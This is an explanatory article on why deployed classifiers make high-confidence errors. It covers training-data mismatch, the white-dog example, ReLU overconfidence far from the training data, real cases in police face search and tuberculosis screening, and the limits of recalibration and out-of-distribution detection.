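# Confident errors in deployed predictive models: how training-data mismatch causes them and how they are found

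## What a confident error is

A confident error is a wrong prediction that a model makes with a high confidence score. Research papers usually call it an "unknown unknown". Hospitals, courts, banks and advertising firms use predictive models to sort cases quickly, and many organisations use the confidence score to decide which predictions a person should check. Reviewers therefore have a fair chance of seeing errors with low scores, but confident errors usually go unchecked. They arise most often when the cases a model is used on differ systematically from the cases it was trained on. Since 2011, researchers have been developing ways to find confident errors without having people check every prediction.

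### Classifiers, confidence and calibration

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are functions that take a description of a case and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". The items in the description are called features. For a photograph of an animal, they might include fur colour and the presence of whiskers; for a web page, its words, links and images. Developers fit the function to training data, which are cases already given their true labels, and then run it on unlabelled cases.

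Most classifiers return a confidence score with each label, here a number from 0 to 1. "Confident" refers to this score, not to a state of mind. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lecture notes from the University of Groningen, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains that users should be able to read the score as the probability that the label is right. A model is calibrated if its scores can be read this way. Suppose a classifier gives each of 200 photographs a score of 0.8. If 160 of the labels are right, the scores at that level are calibrated, but if only 120 are right, the model is overconfident.

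Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A single label is either right or wrong, so no single case can show whether 0.8 was the proper score for it. This makes calibration a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Valdenegro-Toro gives the extreme case of a classifier that attaches the same score to every label, equal to its overall accuracy. If it is right 70% of the time and always returns 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for telling good labels from bad ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model can make confident errors. If it makes 1,000 predictions at 0.95, about 50 of them will be wrong. Most of the errors that researchers look for, however, cluster in particular kinds of cases, where the share of wrong labels is far higher than the scores imply.

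A model can also be well calibrated on one collection of cases and badly calibrated on another, and the cases it is used on are always a different collection from its training data. Training data are fixed once collected, while the conditions they describe can change. Valdenegro-Toro mentions a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs, and a cough, which suggested a possible coronavirus infection during the COVID-19 pandemic but is little cause for worry now. Some differences come from the way firms sell models. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) points out that customers can now rent a ready-made classifier over the web and apply it to their own data, which probably differ from the provider's. Training-data mismatch is a systematic difference of this kind, in which a recognisable type of case is missing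 from the training data, is rare there, or has a different meaning there.

### The white dog

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016). A developer wants a classifier that tells cats from dogs, but in the training photographs all the dogs happen to be black and all the cats white or brown. The features include nose shape, whiskers, eye shape and colour. Several of these would help to separate the two animals, but colour alone separates them perfectly in this collection. A learning procedure may therefore give weight only to colour.

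The resulting model makes no mistakes on photographs like those in the training set. But when a user submits a picture of a white dog, the model returns "cat" with high confidence, and it will do the same for other white dogs. White dogs form what researchers call a blind spot, a region of the feature space (all possible combinations of feature values) where confident errors are concentrated.

Counting confident errors requires a confidence threshold. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) defines an unknown unknown as a case where the predicted label is wrong and the confidence score is above a chosen threshold. A wrong prediction with a score below the threshold is a known unknown, because the low score is itself a warning. People choose the threshold, so the same error can be classified differently. A wrong label with a score of 0.85 is a confident error under a threshold of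 0.8 but a known unknown under a threshold of 0.9.

A label can be right or wrong and its score can be high or low, which gives four combinations. The dark brown animals below were added to the original example because their colour lies between those of the two groups in the training data.

| | Score above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | Correct and confident: a black dog, labelled "dog" | Correct but doubtful: a dark brown cat, labelled "cat" |
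| Label wrong | Confident error, or unknown unknown: a white dog, labelled "cat" | Known unknown: a dark brown dog, labelled "cat" |

Anyone who has the model can tell which column a case belongs to, but identifying its row requires the true label, which must come from another source.

### Where the terms come from, and their other meaning

The terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" in this field go back to a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, about things "we don't know we don't know". *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), a workshop paper about a system that paid people to find web pages a model got wrong, opens with the remark. Its motivating case was a firm that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can keep their brands away from it. The known unknowns were doubtful pages, which existing methods already sent to human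 labellers. The unknown unknowns were hateful pages that the model scored as clearly harmless. A journal article with the same main title followed in 2015, and later papers, including Bansal and Weld's, often credit the term "unknown unknowns" to that version.

Open set recognition, a neighbouring field, uses the same words for something else. It deals with classifiers that, in use, may encounter classes absent from their training data. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, also start from Rumsfeld, but they use "unknown unknown classes" only for classes about which training supplied no information at all. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) formally defines the task as adding one label, "unknown", to a set of known classes to cover everything outside them, then classifying the known cases accurately and rejecting the rest.

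For the cat-and-dog classifier, a photograph of a horse is an input of an unseen class. Neither label is right, so the best response would be to refuse to choose one. The classifier could have labeled the white dog correctly, because "dog" was one of its labels, the training data contained dogs, and the features were good enough to identify one. Rejecting the white dog as unknown would be better than calling it a cat, but it would still be a failure.

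The two ideas can overlap. If the model labels the horse "dog" with a score of 0.97, it makes a confident error on an input from an unseen class. If the score is 0.55, the horse still belongs to an unseen class, but Attenberg and colleagues would call the error a known unknown. Some authors combine the two senses. The survey *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines unknown unknowns as unseen cases from unknown classes or distributions, for which predictions are generally overconfident and false. "Confident error" is the safer term because it refers only to the label and the score, not the cause.

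### Why high confidence makes an error costly

Many organisations use a model's score to decide which cases staff review. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe a common arrangement with two thresholds on the estimated probability that a case is, for example, fraudulent. The system automatically accepts cases above the upper threshold as fraudulent, automatically rejects those below the lower one, and passes the rest to a reviewer. This is a sensible use of reviewers' limited time if the scores are calibrated, but a confident error falls in one of the two automatic zones, so no reviewer sees it. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, make the same point with a photograph that may or may not show a cat, which goes to a person only if the model is uncertain.

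A land-records system in Bangladesh uses a fairly careful form of this arrangement. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a model that reads scanned pages of handwritten registers and drafts the typed records. One wrong digit in a plot number attaches land to the wrong record. The model produces text instead of picking from a short list of labels, but its probabilities serve the same purpose as a classifier's score. If every field on a page reaches a confidence of 0.99 and no validation rule raises a warning, the page gets only a quick check. Otherwise, a reviewer checks every field.

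Munim and colleagues tested the confidence rule on register index pages from 15 villages that were absent from the training data. It passed 2,702 pages to the quick check, and 19 of those contained an error. The overall error rate was low, but in five of the villages fewer than 99% of the passed pages were fully correct. Munim and colleagues therefore advise starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit of the pages that got the quick check. In their system, a person still sees every page and a second person approves every record, whereas a fully automatic system has neither safeguard.

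People who read the scores themselves are not much better protected. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to name the city shown in a photograph, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 70% for one group and 80% for another. The second group followed wrong advice more often (41% against 28%), and only 26% of its members noticed that the AI was overconfident.

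Experience can correct the habit, but under conditions that deployed systems often don't meet. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 participants judged over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was right, with its confidence score as their only useful clue. They were told after every round whether they had judged correctly, and those who had an overconfident AI went from accepting 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds to 19% in the last ten. The hate-speech firm, as Attenberg and colleagues note, usually never finds out when its model passes a hateful page as harmless, whereas a bank that misses a card fraud will eventually hear from the cardholder. The AI in the experiment was also consistently overconfident, so participants could learn to discount every score. That would be a poor remedy in the case of the white dog, because the model's high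 scores for the cats are sound.

### The setting of the search

Work on finding confident errors usually assumes that the searcher has no access to the model's internals. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the model as a black box. The searcher can submit a case and see the predicted label and confidence score, but cannot see the model's inner workings or its training data. They chose this setting because it matches real conditions in health care and the courts. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in sentencing, whose users cannot see how it works or what data it was trained on. An undetected blind spot in such a tool can contribute to a wrong sentence or a wrongful imprisonment.

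Since the searcher cannot tell from the score which confident predictions are wrong, they need true labels from a source outside the model, called an oracle. In practice this is usually a person, perhaps a specialist or a paid online worker, who labels one case at a time. In formal treatments, these labels are assumed to be correct. Each label takes time or money, so the searcher can request only a fixed number, called the label budget.

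To make better use of the budget, the searcher concentrates on one predicted label, the critical class, for which false positives are harmful. A false positive here is any case that wrongly receives the critical label, even if that label sounds benign. For the advertising firm, the critical class is "harmless", because the damage comes from hateful pages that the model labels harmless. Harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful are also errors, but a search focused on this critical class does not cover them.

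The searcher first runs the model on unlabelled cases of the kind it meets in use, and keeps those that receive the critical label with a score above the threshold. Some of these are confident errors, but the model's output doesn't show which. The searcher then groups similar cases together, in the hope that errors with a common cause will fall into the same group, as the white dogs would. The oracle labels a case from one of the groups, and the searcher uses the result to help choose which group to sample next. Labels go increasingly to groups where errors have turned up, with some reserved for unexplored groups. Once enough errors have been found, the developers look for what they have in common and try to fix the fault. They might add photographs of white dogs to the training data, or send every photograph of a white animal to a human reviewer, whatever its score.

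## How training-data mismatch produces confident errors

Training-data mismatch takes several forms. To tell them apart, statisticians write the probability of meeting a case with features x and label y as a product:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how common cases with features x are, and P(y | x) is how often those cases have label y. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) calls a change in P(x) a covariate shift and a change in P(y | x) a concept shift. If white dogs are more common in use than they were in training, that is a covariate shift, because an animal with a dog's face is still a dog. A new rule about who may claim a benefit causes a concept shift, because the same household can get a different label afterwards. Either shift can produce confident errors, and so can incorrect training labels.

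### A subgroup missing from training

The cat-and-dog classifier is simple enough to work through with numbers. Suppose it uses only two features. Coat is +1 for a light animal and −1 for a black one, and face is +1 for a cat's face and −1 for a dog's. The model combines them into a cat score:

cat score = 3 × coat + 1 × face

It then converts the score s into a probability of "cat" with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives 50%, a large positive score gives a probability close to 100%, and a large negative score gives one close to 0%.

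| Animal | In the training data? | Coat | Face | Cat score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light cat | Yes | +1 | +1 | 4 | "cat", 98% |
| Black dog | Yes | −1 | −1 | −4 | "dog", 98% |
| White dog | No | +1 | −1 | 2 | "cat", 88% |
| Black cat | No | −1 | +1 | −2 | "dog", 88% |

The white dog's face lowers the "cat" score from 4 to 2, but the coat has three times as much weight as the face. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the white dog and the black cat are both confident errors.

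Training never corrected the weight on coat because coat and face have the same value in every training photograph. The score on those photographs therefore depends only on the sum of the two weights, which is 4. Weights of 1 for coat and 3 for face would give every training photograph the same score, but would label the white dog "dog" with 88% confidence. Weights of 2 and 2 would also keep the training scores the same, but would leave the white dog at 50%. Neither the training data nor a test on photographs held back from the same collection can distinguish these three models.

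Which of them a real learning procedure arrives at depends on factors that have little to do with cats and dogs, such as its starting weights and how reliably it can detect each feature. Coat colour is visible in almost any photograph, while whiskers may be blurred or out of frame, so colour will often end up with the larger weight.

A single white dog in the training data could have corrected this error. In the usual training method for such a model, each photograph changes each weight by step size × (truth − predicted probability) × feature value, where truth is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. A light cat predicted at 98% raises both weights by the same tiny amount, and so does a black dog. A white dog predicted at 88% "cat" gives a difference of −0.88, which lowers the coat weight and raises the face weight because the two features have opposite signs. With a step size of 1, and ignoring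 the tiny changes from the other photographs, one pass over the white dog changes the weights from 3 and 1 to about 2.1 and 1.9. A second pass changes them to about 1.6 and 2.4, and the model then labels the white dog "dog" with 71% confidence. The weights still add up to 4, so the scores for light cats and black dogs do not change.

### A move to another domain

Sometimes the training data differs as a whole from the data the model sees in use, and no single missing subgroup accounts for the errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained models on Amazon reviews of electronics and then ran them on reviews of books. Many words that mattered in the electronics reviews rarely occur in the book reviews, and some express the opposite sentiment. For example, "predictable" is praise for a battery but a complaint about a plot. A model that learned the word from battery reviews will treat it as a sign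 that a book review is positive, and a few such words together can produce a high score for the wrong label. Switching from electronics to books changes both P(x) and P(y | x).

A change in viewing conditions can shift images to a different domain even when they show the same things. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images under disturbances such as cloud and motion blur. It counted the test images on which a model was confidently wrong and its internal description of the image had also drifted far from that of the clean version. These made up 9.9% of the test images, averaged over 15 encoders (the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers). Pretraining on satellite images evidently did not protect against the disturbances. The share was 14% for encoders pretrained on satellite images and 6% for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

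### A changed relation between features and labels

Two households with the same income, size and rent may not both be eligible for food stamps if they live in different US states, because each state has its own rules. Reddy and colleagues use this example for a model that predicts who receives food stamps. More training data from one state would only make such a model more confident in predictions that follow that state's rules.

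Reddy and colleagues trace many shifts in data to an unrecorded variable that influences both the features and the label. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a made-up case. A university trains a model on past students of a mathematics course, most of whom arrived with a strong background. These students spent little time on the preparatory videos because they already knew the material, and they passed. The model therefore learns to associate little video time with passing. A new student spends little time on the videos because they are struggling. The model predicts a pass with high confidence, so the staff offer no help, and the student fails.

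Some invented numbers show how far the scores can be off. Suppose that, among past students with little video time, 90% had a strong background and 95% of those passed, while only 25% of the others did. The pass rate for the whole group is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.88

so a score of 88% is perfectly calibrated. The next year only 30% of the students with little video time have a strong background. The chances of a strong student and of a weak one are the same as before, but the pass rate for the group is now

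0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.46

The model still gives each of these students an 88% chance of passing, but more than half fail. The features it receives for each student have not changed.

Collecting data from several places doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rose with the observed feature within every environment, but a linear model fitted to the pooled data learned that it fell. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when groups are merged. Adding a variable that carried information about the hidden one improved the predictions. A placement test might do the same in the mathematics course. The simulation supports the explanation of how models learn a wrong relation, but it measured prediction error, not confidence.

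*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a formal example that starts with a model optimal for its training distribution, then makes the labels less predictable as one feature rises from 0 to 1. With five classes, the chance that the model's label is right falls from 100% to 20%, the same as random guessing. The model's scores stay the same because the model does not change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) notes that when only the relation between the inputs and the label has changed, statistics about the inputs contain no signal that could correct the scores.

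### A class hidden in the training labels

Anyone who looked at the photograph of the white dog could label it correctly. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) studies a harder case, in which the training data contain a class that nobody has recorded. In the paper's example, a community health centre trains a model on its own records to diagnose patients with a cough and breathlessness. Some of these patients have lung cancer, but the centre can't afford the CT scanner needed to diagnose it, so its doctors have recorded them as having asthma or pneumonia.

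Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded symptoms. Of these, 95 have pneumonia and five have lung cancer, but the records list all 100 as having pneumonia. A model trained on the records will return "pneumonia" with a score near 100%. It will be wrong about five patients, but a test against the same records would count all five predictions as correct. The mismatch is between the recorded labels and the patients' actual diseases, so these errors can occur even if next year's patients are exactly like those in the training data.

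Zhang and colleagues propose looking for the hidden class by acquiring new features. Their procedure begins when a model keeps performing badly however much data it gets, which suggests that a class is missing. A first model labels the cases it can with high confidence and sets the rest aside. The developers then spend a fixed budget measuring candidate features, such as a scan result, on a sample of patients. In one version, they drop the less useful half of the candidates after each round, so most of the budget goes to the promising ones. They retrain the model with the best new feature and apply it to the cases set aside. A person then examines the cases that remain doubtful, which may belong to the hidden class.

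Zhang and colleagues assume that high-confidence predictions are correct, so their method doesn't look for confident errors, despite the paper's title. In the invented example above, it would accept the pneumonia diagnosis for all five cancer patients. They defend the assumption on practical grounds. Earlier work on confident errors, including that of Lakkaraju and colleagues, assumes that the features are sufficient and that an oracle can give the true label. If the features are insufficient, an oracle who saw only those features would be no better placed than the model to give that label. A search for hidden classes among confident predictions therefore needs an oracle with more information than the model has. At the health centre, this would be someone who can order a scan.

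### Errors far from the training data

All the errors so far involve fairly ordinary inputs. A white dog, for example, has a common coat and a common face, and only the combination is new. Confident errors also occur on inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, and there is a proof that one very common type of neural network must make such errors.

The networks in question consist of units that compute max(0, t), a function known as ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". Each unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network amounts to one linear formula. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the score for class k is

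f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

where the weights v_k and the constant a_k are fixed for that region. The network then turns the scores into confidences with the softmax function, which divides e^(f_k) for each class by the sum of these terms over all classes.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for almost every input x, the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 1 as x is multiplied by an ever larger number α. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak for any normally trained network.

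1. As α grows, the input αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the score for class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. One class has the largest value of v_k · x, except for a negligible set of directions in which there is a tie.
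3. The lead of that class over any other class j is α times a positive number, plus a constant, so it grows without limit. The confidence in the leading class is 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes), and this approaches 1.

The cat classifier, which has just one region, is a simple example of this effect. The white dog's features, +1 and −1, give a score of 2 and a confidence of 88%. Tripling them to +3 and −3 gives a score of 6 and a confidence of 99.8%, although no animal has such a coat or face. The effect does not depend on whether the label is right, or even on whether the input has a right label. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, does not prevent it, because the lead still grows without limit.

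The theorem relies on making α large, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. Hein and colleagues therefore took four networks trained on small images and looked for the smallest α at which each reached 99.9% confidence on scaled random noise. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for the other three. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. But when the researchers forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, each network still had above 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the results. High confidence on meaningless images is thus easy to produce in practice, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

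The result applies to ReLU networks, not to all classifiers. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples, spread their confidence almost evenly over the classes when an input is far from all of them. They saw no way to prevent high confidence on such inputs in a ReLU network without changing its architecture.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, found a small change that is enough. They add one extra class, for inputs that belong to none of the others. An ordinary class has a score that is linear in G(x), the list of numbers the network computes just before its final layer. The extra class gets the score

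w · G(x)² + b

in which G(x)² means that each number in the list is squared, and all the weights w are positive. Far from the training data, G(x) grows roughly in proportion to α, so the ordinary scores grow like α and the extra score like α². If an ordinary score is 4α and the extra score is 0.01α², the ordinary class is well ahead at α = 10, by 40 to 1, but the extra class overtakes it at α = 400. Rashid and colleagues proved that the confidence in an original class can then never approach 1 as α grows, and that in a ReLU network the extra class wins in almost every direction.

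They also point out that networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard range, don't have this particular problem, because their scores can't grow without limit. But limited scores can still produce a confidence of 99%.

### Errors close to the training data

A guarantee about inputs far from the training data is of little use for inputs that resemble it, such as a white dog. To reduce overconfidence, Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise images alongside real ones and penalised confident answers to the noise, or to slightly altered versions of it chosen to make the network as confident as possible. They then tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on images from two other collections. On photographs of house numbers, which look very different from those in CIFAR-10, the network's average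 confidence was 80% after ordinary training and 26% after the new training. On CIFAR-100, a collection of similar-looking photographs in other classes, it was 76% after both.

Rashid and colleagues deal with this by training their extra class on a separate collection of unfamiliar images. This can work for nearby inputs, but it depends on what the collection contains. To make the extra class catch white dogs, a developer would probably have to think of them first, and could then add them to the training data with the right label instead.

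Some confident errors occur without any mismatch. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* describes a model that identifies types of brain tumour on MRI scans. On 450 scans from its ordinary test set, it made 19 errors, 15 of them with a confidence above 0.9. The model was well calibrated overall, and it gave 435 of the 450 scans a score above 0.9, so most of its errors were likely to be among them. About 3% of these confident labels were wrong, which is consistent with the model's scores. Clinicians who reviewed some of the misclassified scans found a number of them ambiguous or atypical.

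### Documented cases

Evidence from real data is less clear than the theory, because researchers can rarely inspect a commercial product's training data and many report accuracy without reporting how confident the wrong predictions were.

Galici and colleagues built models to predict which students would fail a course, and measured how confident the predictions were. They used click records from six courses. Three were university classes of 147 to 292 students, who prepared online before class, and three were open online courses of 2,423 to 18,702 students. The features described behaviour, such as how often a student paused a video or attempted a quiz ahead of schedule. They compared a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with a neural network that processes the course data week by week. They counted a prediction as confident if the estimated probability of failing was at least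 0.75 or at most 0.25.

Both types of model made confident errors in both kinds of course. In the university classes, the neural network made more confident errors than known unknowns, while the random forest made fewer, although their accuracy was similar. The confident errors in these classes were split about evenly between students wrongly expected to pass and students wrongly expected to fail. The open courses had lower rates but many more students, so 2% in the largest affected example meant over 300 people, and 4% in a smaller course meant about 100.

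Training-data mismatch in the narrow sense can't explain these results, because Galici and colleagues drew the test students at random from the same course as the training students. They suggest that the models lacked information. Students who often played and stopped the videos usually passed, but a confused student may do the same, and the click record doesn't distinguish the two. The neural network may also have overfitted, since its probabilities in the small classes were close to 0 or 1 while its accuracy was modest. The research models were run on past records, so no student lost help because of them.

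UK police use the face search in the Police National Database every day. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and Cognitec's software returns the most similar custody photographs, each with a score. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software with pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). The test's reference database held about 180,000 photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. In 3,914 of the searches, it contained no picture of the person, so any match scoring above the threshold was false.

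With a threshold of 0.8, 2.7% of these searches returned a false match, but the rate was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. A threshold of 0.9 removed every false match, but the software then found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, compared with 99.0% at 0.8. The Home Office says the software finds over 99% at the setting the police use, a rate it reached in the laboratory's test only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower.

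The scores in this test measure similarity, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a match. The false matches are confident errors in the practical sense that they scored above the threshold meant to exclude them. Their concentration in one group is consistent with a blind spot, which too few Black women in the training data could plausibly cause. But the National Physical Laboratory did not examine the training data, so the cause has not been established. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every match before the police act on it, and the Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm.

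*A bird species occurrence dataset from passive audio recordings* describes a survey in which researchers ran a bird-sound classifier on recordings from across Gothenburg, Sweden. With a threshold of 0.85, the classifier reported 206 species. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 added another 15, each with only one or two detections. An ornithologist listened to the recordings and found that all of these detections were false, so the classifier had given each wrong label a score between 0.80 and 0.85. A species detected only once or twice in a whole survey is already likely to be a mistake, so this result doesn't give the general error rate at those scores. The researchers wanted a clean list of species and did not investigate why the classifier failed.

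Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis is known to mistake other lung damage for active disease, but the published figures don't show that it makes these errors with high confidence. *Beyond overall accuracy* cites a South African comparison in which the product qXR, with a cut-off score of 0.5, correctly cleared 87.3% of people without active tuberculosis who had never had the disease, but 37.3% of those who had. Old scars can look like active disease. So can silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling stone dust. In *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, qXR flagged 90% of patients with silicosis as possible tuberculosis cases, and two other products flagged 60% and 40%, though there were only about ten such patients.

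All these figures count X-rays above a cut-off, so a false alarm scored 0.51 counts the same as one scored 0.99. *The Case for Local AI Development*, on former miners in southern Africa, reports the AUC, which is the chance that a system scores a random patient with the disease above a random person without it. The best system's AUC was over 98% against normal X-rays, but 81% for detecting tuberculosis among X-rays that showed tuberculosis, silicosis or both. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same whether every wrong score were 0.55 or 0.95, provided the order did not change.

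## Why confidence scores and unlabelled data do not expose the errors

Developers would prefer to find confident errors using signals that are easier to get than true labels. They can look at predictions with low confidence scores, recalibrate the scores, measure how unusual each input is, or estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases. These methods are useful, but each can miss a white dog that a model confidently labels "cat".

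### Low confidence and unstable labels

Uncertainty sampling sends the oracle the cases with the lowest confidence. This is a sensible way to improve a model, because these cases lie near the boundary between labels, where a few corrections can move it. Attenberg and colleagues note that several related strategies, such as labelling the cases on which a committee of models disagrees, do essentially the same thing. A searcher who labelled only the least confident cases would find the most errors per label, but they would all be known unknowns.

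*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes an extreme case. To label a large collection cheaply, experts label the cases an AI is uncertain about, and the AI's labels are accepted for the rest. If the AI is always wrong but certain about one group, and always right but uncertain about another, the experts label the whole second group, where there is nothing to correct. As a safeguard, the experts first label a random sample, which is used to set the uncertainty threshold so that the share of wrong labels in the finished collection very probably stays below a chosen tolerance. But the tolerance applies to the collection as a whole, so if it is 5%, a blind spot containing 2% of the cases could be wrong throughout without breaking the guarantee. Candès and colleagues suggest correcting the uncertainty scores cluster by cluster, which again requires expert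 labels.

Low scores also become less informative as conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* tested the effect of setting aside the 10% of images a satellite-image classifier was least confident about. When the images were clear, this improved accuracy on the rest. As simulated cloud thickened, average accuracy over all images fell from 84% to 15%, and the improvement shrank towards zero.

Another way to look for errors is to check whether the predicted label stays the same when the input changes slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six small changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation or a little extra brightness, and counted how often the label stayed the same. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, this count had an AUC of 0.508 for telling right labels from wrong ones, which is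 no better than chance. The margin between the top two classes had an AUC of 0.773. A model's output therefore contains some information about errors even among its confident predictions, at least on ordinary test images, although each run had only about 15 such errors.

Kalita and Singh also proved that a change can alter the label only if it moves the class scores a distance of at least the margin divided by √2. Confident predictions usually have large margins whether they are right or wrong, so small changes rarely alter them. For example, a white dog is still white in a slightly brighter photograph. Stability was more useful where something had corrupted the scores, with an AUC of 0.83 for telling deliberately manipulated images from clean ones, compared with 0.37 for confidence.

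### Recalibration on held-out data

If a model's confidence scores are too high, developers can try to correct them. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by a constant T before converting them into confidences. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled cases held back from training. A T above 1 lowers every confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

Temperature scaling would make the cat-and-dog classifier more confident in its error. The held-out photographs show only light cats and black dogs, and the model labels all of them correctly with 98% confidence, so it appears underconfident. Setting T to 0.5 to correct this doubles every score. Confidence for light cats rises from 98% to 99.97%, but the white dog's score also rises from 2 to 4, which raises confidence in the wrong label "cat" from 88% to 98%.

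Recalibrating on data unlike the deployment data often doesn't help. *Beyond Accuracy* chose T on 400 clear images and tested the models under moderate cloud. For encoders pretrained on satellite images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before recalibration and 0.403 after. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibration works well under mild disturbances but can leave a model worse calibrated than before under severe ones.

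Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, had more success improving calibration on shifted data. They trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on real shifts, such as a new mammography scanner or a different way of staining tissue. For single models, adding unrelated photographs of textures to the held-out data worked best, and about one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging the predictions of several models also helped. However, the textures often did harm when models were averaged, and better calibration on shifted data often meant worse calibration on ordinary data.

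Averaging helped less in *Beyond Accuracy*, perhaps because the averaged models shared one encoder and differed only in their final layer. Models that receive the same features from an encoder are likely to make errors on the same images.

Even a good correction of this kind improves the scores only on average. With two classes, temperature scaling keeps the predicted labels and the order of the confidences, so it cannot separate a white dog misclassified as a cat from a real cat that had the same score. It may lower the white dog's score enough to send it for human review, but every correct prediction that had the same score or a lower one would be sent too.

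### Detectors of unusual inputs

An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input, or the model's internal representation of it, lies from the training data, and it needs no labels for the new cases. It is most likely to flag inputs far from anything in training, including those on which ReLU networks are certain to become overconfident.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many detectors on several kinds of image classifier and found that the best choice depended on the classifier and on how unfamiliar the images were. In convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, scores based on the margin worked best for images close to the training data. Detectors that use distances and directions in the network's internal description became more competitive for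 images further away. Simple scores computed from the model's probabilities were best at detecting ordinary misclassifications, so specialised detectors added little when the inputs looked familiar.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could use measurements of a trained network to predict which detectors would suit it, without showing it any unusual images. Choosing detectors this way reduced the average performance gap to the best available detector by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single detector. This makes choosing a detector easier, but the chosen detector still has to pick up whatever is unusual about the input.

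If a network describes animals mainly by colour, it will describe a white dog and a white cat similarly. *Beyond Accuracy* found a related problem when it tested encoders under cloud, blur and sensor noise. The internal descriptions from satellite-pretrained encoders changed less than those from encoders pretrained on everyday photographs (similarity to the clean version was about 0.82 versus 0.61, where 1 means no change), but they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. The paper still presents internal descriptions as a more promising warning signal than confidence, but it did not test whether they lead to better-calibrated predictions.

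Many confident errors occur on ordinary inputs, such as the struggling students' click records or the undiagnosed cancer patients' symptoms described earlier. An unusual input can also be labelled correctly, so a detector's alarm doesn't prove that the model made an error.

### Estimates of accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate how many of a model's labels are wrong in a new collection, without identifying which ones. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simple one, average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of held-out cases. The developer finds the score below which 8% of those cases fall, say 0.7. If 20% of the new cases score below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 20%.

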